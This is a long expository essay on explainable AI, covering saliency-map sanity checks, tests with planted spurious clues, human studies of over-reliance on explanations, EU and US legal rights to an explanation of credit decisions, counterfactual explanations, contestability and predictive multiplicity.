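Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed substantially when the network was scrambled. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the network, gave almost the same map for a trained network and a scrambled one, and so did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

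After the researchers scrambled several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in the integrated gradients map, but the signed scores no longer correlated with the original ones. The bird remained visible partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the input's difference from the baseline, which reproduces much of the picture when the baseline is black. A person looking at the map could therefore mistake it for a sensible explanation of the scrambled network's behaviour.

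Later work gave reasons to read less into both a pass and a failure on this test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two methods pass with a small repair, which cancelled out pixels that support a different label more strongly. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed when the pictures contained several objects and only one determined the label. When a picture contains a single object on an empty background, the maps from a trained and an untrained network may both outline that object. The original failures still show that a convincing map can be almost independent of the model, but a pass shows only that the map depends on the weights in some way.

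### Planting a false clue

A harder test is to give the model a known fault and check whether the explanation exposes it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird was in front of sky and every dog was in front of bamboo. The network then classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had learned to tell the backgrounds apart.

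The researchers compared maps from 15 methods with each method's own map of the empty background, using a measure of visual similarity on which 1 means identical. The scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the maps showed the fault, but it is weaker than it looks because each method was compared with its own output. When the reference was instead a plain mask that marked all of the background and none of the animal, 13 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 and the other two scored below 0.1.

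The maps did not reveal another fault, mislabeled training images. When the researchers gave a tenth of the training images the wrong label, the map for an image was nearly the same whether the network had trained on it with the correct label or the wrong one (similarity of 0.73 to 0.99).

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) added the most important comparison, a model without the fault. The researchers added a signal (a hospital's tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the signal if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%. The figures below show how closely the maps for tagged images matched a map that marked only the tag.

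| Method | Hand X-rays, model relies on tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dogs, model relies on tag | Dogs, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

On the X-rays, the maps marked the tag more clearly when the model relied on it. On the dog pictures there was hardly any difference, and the plain gradient marked the tag slightly more when the model ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted would not know whether the model had a fault. Maps of untagged images would not reveal the tag to someone who did not already suspect it, and no method reliably exposed the blur. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this, using a different measure to argue that some explanations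 may reveal signals the user does not know about.

More recent evidence supports the worry about false alarms. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs. One training set had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second had it on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. Models trained on the first set used the watermark. Their performance fell from 0.92 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, on images where the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats.

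All five attribution methods highlighted the watermark for all three kinds of model, including the kind trained on images without watermarks. An edge detector gave similar maps. The presence of a watermark in a test image explained over 45% of the variation in how much importance the methods assigned to that area, while the watermark's usefulness as a clue in training explained at most 3%.

These results cast doubt on the evidence for a well-known finding. In 2019, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation to conclude that a model recognised horses by a photographer's watermark. Clark and colleagues tested the same method with the same settings, and it highlighted watermarks whether or not the model relied on them. The horse model may well have relied on the watermark, but the heatmap alone was not good evidence that it did.

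### Do the theorems describe only worst cases?

Defenders of importance scores can reply that the theorems concern worst-case models, while developers work with ordinary models and need only a hint. Günther and colleagues accept part of this, calling explanations a useful heuristic for exploring data and debugging code, where an occasional wrong conclusion does little harm.

The first half of the reply is only partly right. Fokkema and colleagues prove that bad cases exist, and Günther and colleagues' negative results allow models to be arbitrarily complex, so neither shows that a particular bank's model is a bad case. But Bilodeau and colleagues found that feature-importance scores did little better than guessing on networks they had trained in the usual way on real data.

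The second half has better support. LIME exposed the newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers, and integrated gradients led researchers to a design flaw in a network for molecules. In both cases the scores suggested a fault that people could then confirm by other means. The planted-signal tests suggest that this is likely to work when the fault is visible, sits in one place, and appears in the cases the developer examines.

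Better procedures can also make the scores more informative. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) divides images into blocks, pools the scores for each block over a whole dataset, and uses statistical tests to compare several models, so that a conclusion does not depend on one striking picture. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) put a coloured patch on a growing share of the dog pictures in a training set, from none to all. As the share grew, its method's scores correctly concentrated more on the patch.

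Newer methods can also mislead. *Hide and Seek* (2026) tested methods that score whole concepts instead of pixels, using classifiers that relied less and less on real concepts and more on a planted shortcut. The scores for the real concepts should have fallen, but on photographs of faces, one method's scores rose. The correlation between its scores and the classifiers' accuracy on clean images was −0.84.

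The evidence supports using feature-importance scores to decide what to test next, but not treating them as test results. A developer misled by a score loses an afternoon, whereas an applicant may lose years acting on one and cannot run the model to check it first.

### What a score does establish

Some conclusions follow from the scores without any trust in the model's good behaviour, as long as the software has calculated them exactly:

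- SHAP values and integrated gradients leave no part of the gap they divide unaccounted for.
- A non-zero interventional SHAP value proves that the model uses the feature for some inputs, though possibly only for combinations that no real person has. A value of zero does not prove that the model ignores it, because positive and negative effects can cancel out.
- If the formula is known to be a plain sum, like the second bank's, each SHAP value describes that feature's own term exactly.
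- Gradients and one-at-a-time changes are exact for the single change they measure, and for no other.

The first bank's applicant can conclude from the value of −0.10 that the formula uses the district and that the district accounts for half of the gap between 0.2 and the average. The applicant cannot tell from this value whether moving would bring approval, or whether a better income and record would. Someone at the bank can answer both questions by running the model on changed versions of the application. With three yes-or-no features, there are only seven such versions.

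## Do explanations help the people who read them judge better?

Most studies of explanations don't have people use them. Ashley Suh and colleagues titled their 2025 literature review after its result, *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. The studies that do involve people measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse.

### Trust, agreement and accuracy

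Suppose a loan officer at the invented bank sees the model's recommendation for each application and can overrule it. To find out whether explanations help her, a researcher could ask how much she trusts the model, record how often she follows it, or check how often her final decision is right. These measures can give different results. She may say she trusts the model but still overrule it, or she may follow it more often and become worse at spotting its mistakes.

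Suppose the model is right about 80 of every 100 applications. Without explanations, the officer follows it 75% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Explanations lead her to follow it 90% of the time.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations she follows | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong recommendations she overrules | 5 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 65 of 100 | 74 of 100 |

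Her accuracy rises by nine points, although she now catches fewer than half as many of the model's errors. Anything that made her agree with the model more often would have had the same effect, and she would be right 80 times in 100 if she accepted all the model's decisions without reading the applications. If the model were right only 40 times in 100, the same increase in agreement would lower her accuracy from 45 to 42 percent.

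Over-reliance means following a model when it is wrong. A study can detect it only if some of its cases contain wrong advice and the researchers report those cases separately. Recording people's own judgement before they see the advice also helps. In 2023, Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed measuring two rates: how often people switch from a wrong answer to correct advice, and how often they keep a correct answer when the advice is wrong. An explanation that merely makes people more likely to follow advice, right or wrong, raises the first rate and lowers the second.

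Many encouraging results come from studies that cannot detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the diagnostic advice was correct, as its authors acknowledge. In such a test, agreeing with the model more often raises a person's measured accuracy.

### Flat prices and a visible formula

An explanation might fail to help because it misrepresents the model. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) ruled this out by showing people the model itself. Across four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a linear formula.

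The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Four groups saw the same flats and the same predictions, but the formula used either two features or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. If m is the model's prediction, u the participant's final estimate and a the actual price, then

distance from the model = |m − u|

error = |a − u|

The first number measures agreement, and the second measures accuracy. Participants also rated their confidence in the model from 1 to 5, which measures trust.

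People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they had understood it. They were also 0.25 points more confident in it than people who saw the eight-feature black box. Yet they followed it no more closely, and their estimates were no more accurate. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates for ordinary flats, where the model beat the average participant in every group.

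The last flat in the test had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 per bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its price was much too high. Participants who could see the weights corrected this error less than those who could not, even though the $350,000 figure was on their screens. On a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people without any model made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights did worse than those with a black box. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave similar results.

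The later experiments suggest a reason. In the third, 1,000 participants estimated every price before they met the model. The researchers then calculated how far each person moved towards its advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. By this measure, the two-feature visible formula and the eight-feature black box influenced people about equally. But people who saw the formula's weights corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already looked at the flats properly. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying that a flat was unusual, and for them the harm from seeing the formula almost disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think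 the formula had taken up attention that people needed for the flat.

The participants were laypeople, and an estate agent would probably have noticed the third bathroom. The participants also received a flat fee of a few dollars, so bad guesses did not reduce their pay.

### Clinicians and a biased model

Explanations do not reliably help professionals judge better. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read up to nine case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw a model's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. The explanations were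 heatmaps of the chest X-ray.

Some predictions came from an ordinary model and others from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. The clinicians' accuracy without a model was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from that figure in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
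| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about two of the eleven points lost to the biased model, a difference that was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have a modest benefit, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not make up the full loss.

Careless reading is not a fair explanation for all of this. A heatmap can mark a region of an X-ray, but it cannot show that the region matters because it reveals the patient's age. The maps may also have been poor evidence of what the model relied on, as the planted-watermark experiments suggest. The flat-price experiments therefore show more clearly that readers can miss a visible fault, while the clinical study is a better guide to what happens when a hospital buys a model that comes with heatmaps.

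A systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes a similar result for a model that was not deliberately biased. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with a model's prediction, then with a SmoothGrad map as well. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7%, then to 88.5%. The last increase was not statistically significant, and practice could account for some of it because the conditions came one after another. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. One of these eight was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated Grad-CAM maps highly for trust and clarity, but those ratings do not establish that the maps improved diagnosis.

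Pooled results are consistent with these studies. In a 2022 meta-analysis, Schemmer and colleagues found that people given a model's predictions and explanations outperformed people working alone, but not people given only the predictions. A 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found that, on average, a person working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two working alone. Whether the system provided explanations made no significant difference.

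### When explanations have worked

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested whether explanations of a model's answers helped people judge the tone of reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test. The explanations made people more likely to accept the model's answer, right or wrong, and did not make the person and model together more accurate. Many of the disappointing results fit this pattern. An explanation looks like a reason to accept the answer, and most people do not check closely enough whether it is a good one.

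One exception is an experiment in the original LIME paper, in which people rightly trusted a bad model less after seeing explanations of its predictions. Ribeiro and colleagues had deliberately built the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students with some training in machine learning. Before seeing any explanations, ten students trusted the model and twelve mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing the patches LIME highlighted, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The experiment was small and had no control group.

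The students had several advantages over the clinicians. Their task was to judge the model, whereas the clinicians had to diagnose a patient and could examine the model only while doing so. The students also knew that classifiers pick up accidental clues, and anyone can recognize snow once it is highlighted.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) argue that people weigh the effort of checking an explanation against what they would gain from it. In their five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard, because following a marked route is much quicker than solving the maze. The benefit shrank when the explanation was hard to read. Higher pay for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong advice.

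Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld drew a more general conclusion the same year, that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the reader verify the answer. This accounts for most of the results here, and it suggests that feature importance will help little. If the loan officer reads that the district contributed −0.10 to an applicant's score, she cannot tell whether that figure is correct or absurd, because she has no other way of knowing what the district should contribute. But if the explanation includes a default in 2024, she can check the file to see whether it belongs to this applicant.

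How a bank or hospital organizes the work may matter more than the explanation. In a 2021 study of 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that people relied too heavily on the model less often when the design made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing the model's, than when they were only given explanations. People also liked these designs least, so a hospital that chose its software by staff preference could easily end up with the version that lets the most errors through.

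In one experiment covered by the medical-imaging review, 118 people saw counterfactual images or explanations from LIME or another attribution method. The counterfactual images scored highest for understanding, trust and satisfaction. This is a reason to test them further, but the participants were not medical experts, and none of these outcomes measures diagnostic accuracy.

Most of these experiments used older and simpler models than those now in use. The weakness they found is mainly in how people read explanations, so a better model will not remove it. A better model might even worsen it, because someone who has seen a model be right 99 times has little reason to study its next explanation.

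### What explanations do for the people being judged

Applicants and defendants usually see an explanation after the decision, when they have to decide whether to accept the outcome. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) gave 267 people a loan-approval scenario. Explanations made participants feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. They found no evidence that human oversight had an effect.

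The evidence from courts is more favorable, but it concerns how fair a procedure seems. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia) found in two experiments that people consider an AI judge less fair than a human one, and that a hearing and more interpretable decisions both narrow the gap. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026), 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, and having a human judge review an algorithm's recommendation also narrowed the gap. Such review may not make decisions more accurate. The clinicians also had the final word, but they followed the biased model often enough to lose eleven points of accuracy.

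*People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a ResponseSource press release from November 2026, describes a study of what people would do after losing a court case decided with the help of AI. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine this situation. One group read how the AI worked, another read how it had reached its recommendation, and the third got no explanation. Participants answered every question on a seven-point scale.

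| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process is reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works), 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

Feeling respected accounted for 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust. Even with explanations, the average intention to appeal stayed above the middle of the scale.

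The researchers present this as a way for courts to strengthen trust and perceived legitimacy. The argument has some merit. People obey the law partly because they believe its procedures are fair, and an appeal against a correct ruling costs the loser money and delays other people's cases. Someone who loses a case and understands why has also been treated better than someone who is told only the result.

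But a lower average intention to appeal is consistent with very different results. Suppose 100 people lose their cases and ten of the rulings are wrong.

| | Correct rulings appealed | Wrong rulings appealed | All appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 54 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 60 |
| An explanation that only reassures | 45 of 90 | 5 of 10 | 50 |
| An explanation that exposes errors | 41 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 50 |

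Both explanations cut appeals by ten. Compared with giving no explanation, the first leaves one more unjust decision unappealed, while the second leads to appeals against three more. The Dublin averages correspond to the last column, so they cannot distinguish the two explanations. The loan officer example raised the same problem, but here the person who may rely too much on the model is the one who lost the case.

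In the Dublin figures, a general account of how an AI system works reduced the intention to appeal almost as much as an account of the result did. This is grounds for suspicion, because a general account contains very little information about whether the system got a particular case right. Some of the reduction may be reasonable, since learning that a system is carefully built is weak evidence that its output is correct. The rest looks like reassurance. If explanations reduce appeals mainly by making people feel respected, a courteous but false explanation might reduce them just as much.

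Yurrita and colleagues point out that people need solid arguments to contest a decision meaningfully, and need explanations to find those arguments. By that standard, a good explanation should sometimes produce more complaints, and those complaints don't mean that it failed to communicate. In Australia, for example, publicity about income averaging gave people grounds to dispute demands that they repay welfare benefits.

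A better experiment would give some participants a ruling with a mistake in it, such as somebody else's conviction on their record, and test whether the explanation made them more likely to appeal and the other participants less likely. The cases would still be imaginary. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review, *AI and justice* (2026), found no study of how AI assistance had affected people in the UK whose own legal problems were handled with it. The evaluations it found had questioned the staff who operate the systems.

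## What must a person be told by law, and is it enough to challenge the decision?

### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract for €10 a month because of her credit standing, which Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed automatically. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The court that had to enforce this finding did not know what to order, so it asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises its answer of 27 February 2025.

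Article 22 of the GDPR generally prohibits fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. When an exception allows such a decision, the person can usually ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to information about the logic behind it.

The CJEU held that a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested that a company could tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. The explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

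Handing over the algorithm does not meet this standard, because the court did not consider an algorithm a concise and intelligible explanation. A neural network with billions of weights is obviously neither. Even the invented bank's one-line formula would not tell the applicant that the bank has recorded a 0 for their credit record, which they need to know.

Companies must also tell people in advance, in general terms, how they make automated decisions. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, reads the CJEU's ruling as confirming that people can demand an explanation of their own case under Article 15. Some lawyers had argued that the article requires only the general information, but Radtke objects that a request would then tell people nothing new.

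A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to a court or a supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically exclude the right to an explanation whenever a trade secret is at stake. The legal commentary *Dun & Bradstreet* still calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who contest decisions, because it excludes in-depth technical information and makes the balancing procedure burdensome. The criticism is fair when it comes to independent checks. The Houston teachers' expert could not reproduce their scores even with some access to the code, and a customer with a plain-language summary has much less to work with.

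### When a score is already a decision

When a bank refused someone a loan because of a bad SCHUFA score, the bank used to blame SCHUFA, and SCHUFA would reply that it only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. In December 2023, the CJEU ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it when deciding whether to deal with someone. SCHUFA can therefore owe the applicant an explanation, even though the bank refused the loan.

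Germany's Federal Court of Justice applied this ruling in four judgments on 21 October 2026. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of the cases. In 2023 a man received a letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it had sent to companies about him over the previous twelve months. The estimated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% in reports to the same bank, and the letter did not explain the variation. In the letter, SCHUFA rated each type of data, such as past payment problems or the length of his credit history, on a scale from "++" to "–".

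The appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the most influential criteria. SCHUFA appealed to the federal court and won in all four cases (Rijo, 2026, *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*). But the federal court sent the cases back to Dresden for a new hearing, and its reasons help the claimants more than the outcome suggests.

SCHUFA won because the Dresden judges had thought it irrelevant whether the scores had harmed anyone. The federal court held that the right to an explanation exists only if another company relied heavily on the score in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA also calculates a "base score", which it says it shows only to the person concerned. If that is true, SCHUFA does not have to explain that score.

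Few customers can prove what happened inside a bank, so the court reduced what they have to prove. They need to show that SCHUFA sent a company a score and that the company made an unfavourable decision at around the same time. The court then presumes that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six regional appeal courts had required more proof from claimants.

The judges found the 2023 letters inadequate on weights wherever the right applies. SCHUFA must explain which criteria lead to each rating and how it weighs the types of data against one another. It must also address obvious oddities, such as a score that jumps from 2% to 22%. It does not have to disclose a complex formula or describe every step in the calculation, but it cannot refuse to explain by citing trade secrets in general. LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court, had already required an explanation of which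 data affect a score, how, and with what weight. The Dresden court must now decide how much detail SCHUFA has to give, according to the news report *SCHUFA-Urteil* (2026).

Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the easier proof but objects that people get an explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat. She thinks this turns a right to control one's own data into a tool for limiting damage. Her objection is strongest for people who want to plan, because someone who intends to apply for a mortgage next year has no right under this ruling to know what to improve, even though the information would be most useful then. SCHUFA had already published the points for its new score before the ruling, but other scoring companies can still rely on the judgment.

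### Newer rights in Europe

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing, and a chance to give their own view and have the lender review the decision. These rights also apply when the assessment is only partly automated, so a bank cannot avoid them by having an employee sign off on every refusal.

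On the same day, a new scoring rule in Germany's data protection act took effect. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, had complained that the draft banned the use of address data without exception. Under such a ban, the invented bank would have to drop the district from its formula, which would protect applicants from this feature more reliably than any explanation of how much it counted.

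Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies to decisions based on the output of "high-risk" AI systems, including those used in credit, hiring, education and access to public benefits. People significantly affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Radtke therefore expects it to add little to the GDPR, except where people need to know what part an AI system played or how several systems interacted.

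Most of the Act, including Article 86, was due to apply from August 2026. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for some systems, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Article 86 is not in the chapter that contains those duties, but it applies only to systems that count as high-risk, so people may have trouble using it before December 2027.

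### Specific reasons in the United States

American law requires less explanation but entitles more people to it. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. This applies whether a person, a points table or a neural network made the decision. The reasons must be specific, so telling applicants that they did not reach the required score is not enough.

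The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered, and that giving more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short. An applicant can learn where to look for an error, but not how large the error would have to be to change the decision.

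The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the main reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below those who only just passed, or below all applicants. In the invented bank's formula, 0.2 + 0.4·I·D + 0.2·P, income and record have no separate points, so they count as one factor. The refused applicant has 0 on every factor. The applicants who only just passed have a good income and record but are in a high-risk district, and they score 0.6.

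| Comparison group | Shortfall on income and record | Shortfall on district |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who only just passed | 0.4 | 0 |
| All applicants | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The first comparison, with people who only just passed, correctly gives income and record as the only reason for the refusal. The second, with the average, produces a tie. SHAP also compares the applicant with the average, but it splits the joint 0.1 between income and record and puts the district first. The choice of baseline can therefore decide which reason appears in a legally required letter. The first comparison suits a refusal better because it takes account of the threshold.

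In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, issued a circular stating that a lender may not use a complex model if this leaves the lender unable to give specific and accurate reasons. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. But a circular only interprets the law, so withdrawing one does not change a lender's duties. The Act and Regulation B make no exception for models that are hard to explain.

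| Rule | Who must explain | When | What the person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | Whoever made the automated decision, which can be a scoring company | On request, if a fully automated decision seriously affected the person | Which data counted, and how |
| Consumer Credit Directive | The lender | On request, if the credit assessment used automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, and a review |
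| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using a high-risk system | On request, if a decision based on its output seriously affected the person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Regulation B (US) | The lender | After refusing credit | The specific main reasons |

### Do importance scores meet the European standard?

None of these European rulings concerned SHAP or LIME, but the German court's reasons suggest that a letter listing SHAP values would not be enough. SCHUFA's scale from "++" to "–" showed people which types of data had counted for or against them and roughly how much. SHAP values give the same information more precisely, but the court wanted the criteria behind the ratings and the weights that connect them.

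When a formula is a plain sum, such as the second bank's 0.2 + 0.1·I + 0.1·D + 0.2·P, the weights fully explain how the bank used each input. At the first bank, income has no single weight, because it adds 0.4 for people with a clean record and nothing for everybody else. The SHAP value of −0.05 averages over these cases, so it doesn't explain how the bank used the applicant's income. Telling the applicant that income and a clean record count only together would explain it.

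SHAP values also don't show how far different data would have changed the result. The CJEU suggested giving people this information, which is called a counterfactual explanation. The two banks have identical SHAP values for the refused applicant, yet a better income and record would be enough for approval at one bank but not the other.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, in a paper about the GDPR. Such an explanation gives a change to the inputs that would have led to a different decision, with everything else the same, for example "with €5,000 more income you would have got the loan". They wanted these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and get a better one next time. A company can produce them by running the model on changed inputs, without examining its internal workings.

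To find one, software searches for an altered case x′ that makes this quantity as small as possible:

λ·(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the actual case, f is the model and y′ is the output the person wants. The first term is large if the altered case misses that output, and the second grows with the distance between the altered case and the real one. The software raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. Wachter and colleagues suggested measuring distance by

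d(x, x′) = Σ |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| / MADᵢ

where MADᵢ is the median absolute deviation of feature i, a measure of how much people typically differ on it. Without this division, a change of one euro would count as much as a change of one credit card.

Suppose an applicant would get a loan with either €6,000 more income or two fewer credit cards. If the typical deviation is €12,000 for income and one for cards, the distances are 0.5 and 2. The software recommends the higher income because that distance is smaller, even though the applicant could cancel two cards in an afternoon. The distance measures how unusual a change is in the population, which may have little to do with how hard it is for one person.

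At the invented bank, the closest case to the applicant's that would be approved has a good income and record. This counterfactual is exactly true, the applicant can understand it, and it meets the CJEU's suggestion, but it does not show whether the refusal was right.

### Changing your circumstances or changing the decision

An applicant who wants recourse accepts that the bank was right to refuse and asks what to do differently, while one who contests the decision says it was wrong and wants it reversed. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that researchers have developed detailed methods for recourse but neglected contestability, partly because nobody had defined it precisely.

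They start from the lender's own aims. The bank wants to lend to people who will repay. It cannot know who will, so it estimates the probability from the features and sets a threshold τ, which expresses how much risk it accepts. Three decisions can then come apart:

- The ideal decision approves everyone who would in fact repay.
- The decision the features support approves if p(x) > τ, where p is the true probability of repayment for people with features x.
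- The actual decision approves if p̂(x̃) > τ, where p̂ is the model's estimate and x̃ is the data on file.

The actual decision can be wrong because the model is wrong (p̂ differs from p) or the data are wrong (x̃ differs from x). Even if both are right, the features may leave out something that shows this person would repay. Someone who proves any of these has an argument that the bank should accept by its own standards. The argument does not depend on changing the bank's values or going to court.

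### Why an explanation finds an error only somewhere nearby

Legal scholars have often argued that explanations help people contest decisions by exposing something absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues test this idea under the assumption most favourable to it, that the person is right about what is absurd.

Suppose a refused applicant learns from a counterfactual explanation that €50 more income a month would have secured the loan. The applicant objects that two people who differ so little should get the same decision. Even if that is right, the correct decision could be to refuse both, in which case the applicant's refusal was correct. Any threshold also separates some very similar people, and sometimes this is justified. A lender may treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently because only the adult can legally sign the contract.

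LIME supports an even weaker conclusion. Suppose its scores show that asking for a larger loan slightly raises the chance of approval. This looks backwards, and if LIME's formula fits the model closely enough, some of the model's probabilities near this case must be wrong. But the model's estimate might rise from 0.20 to 0.22 when it should fall to 0.18. All three values are below the approval threshold of 0.55, so refusal is right in every case.

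Freiesleben and colleagues prove versions of these results and reach a similar conclusion about anchors, which are rules that nearly guarantee a decision. They use "somewhere contestability" for the finding that a nearby decision is wrong, and "somewhere inaccuracy" for the finding that only a nearby probability is wrong. Most models have errors somewhere, so neither finding is a reason to reverse a particular refusal. The researchers expect similar results for other explanation methods, but they have not analysed SHAP or methods that examine a model's internal workings.

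### Equally good models that disagree

Some of the choices developers make when they train a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers the training starts from. Different choices can produce models that predict equally well overall but disagree about individuals. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity, and they call the set of equally good models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

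The two invented banks' formulas would be an example if one bank had trained both and found that they predicted repayment equally well. An applicant from a high-risk district with a good income and record scores 0.6 with the first formula and 0.4 with the second. Whether this person gets a loan depends on which formula the bank happened to keep. The applicant with 0 on everything scores 0.2 with both, so could not use this argument.

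Now suppose a bank has ten equally good models, and four would approve an applicant while six would refuse. If approval is right, six models are wrong, and if refusal is right, four are. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about this person. In general, the bound is

θ = min(share of models that approve, share that refuse)

This assumes that the data are correct and that the bank has no good reason to prefer the model it uses. The bank must also draw the comparison models at random and without looking at the applicant's data. Otherwise, anyone could keep training models until one approved the application.

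| Models that approve | Models that refuse | θ | Position of an applicant whom the bank refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | Most models agree with the bank |
| 4 | 6 | 0.4 | The models are divided |
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | The bank happens to use the one model that refuses |

θ does not show which side the majority is on, so it is as low in the last row as in the first, even though the applicant in the last row has the best case of the three. A bank should therefore report the split itself. A θ of 0.4 describes the procedure of picking one model, though it is easy to misread as a 40% chance that the refusal was wrong. If refusal is right, the bank picked one of the six models that got it right.

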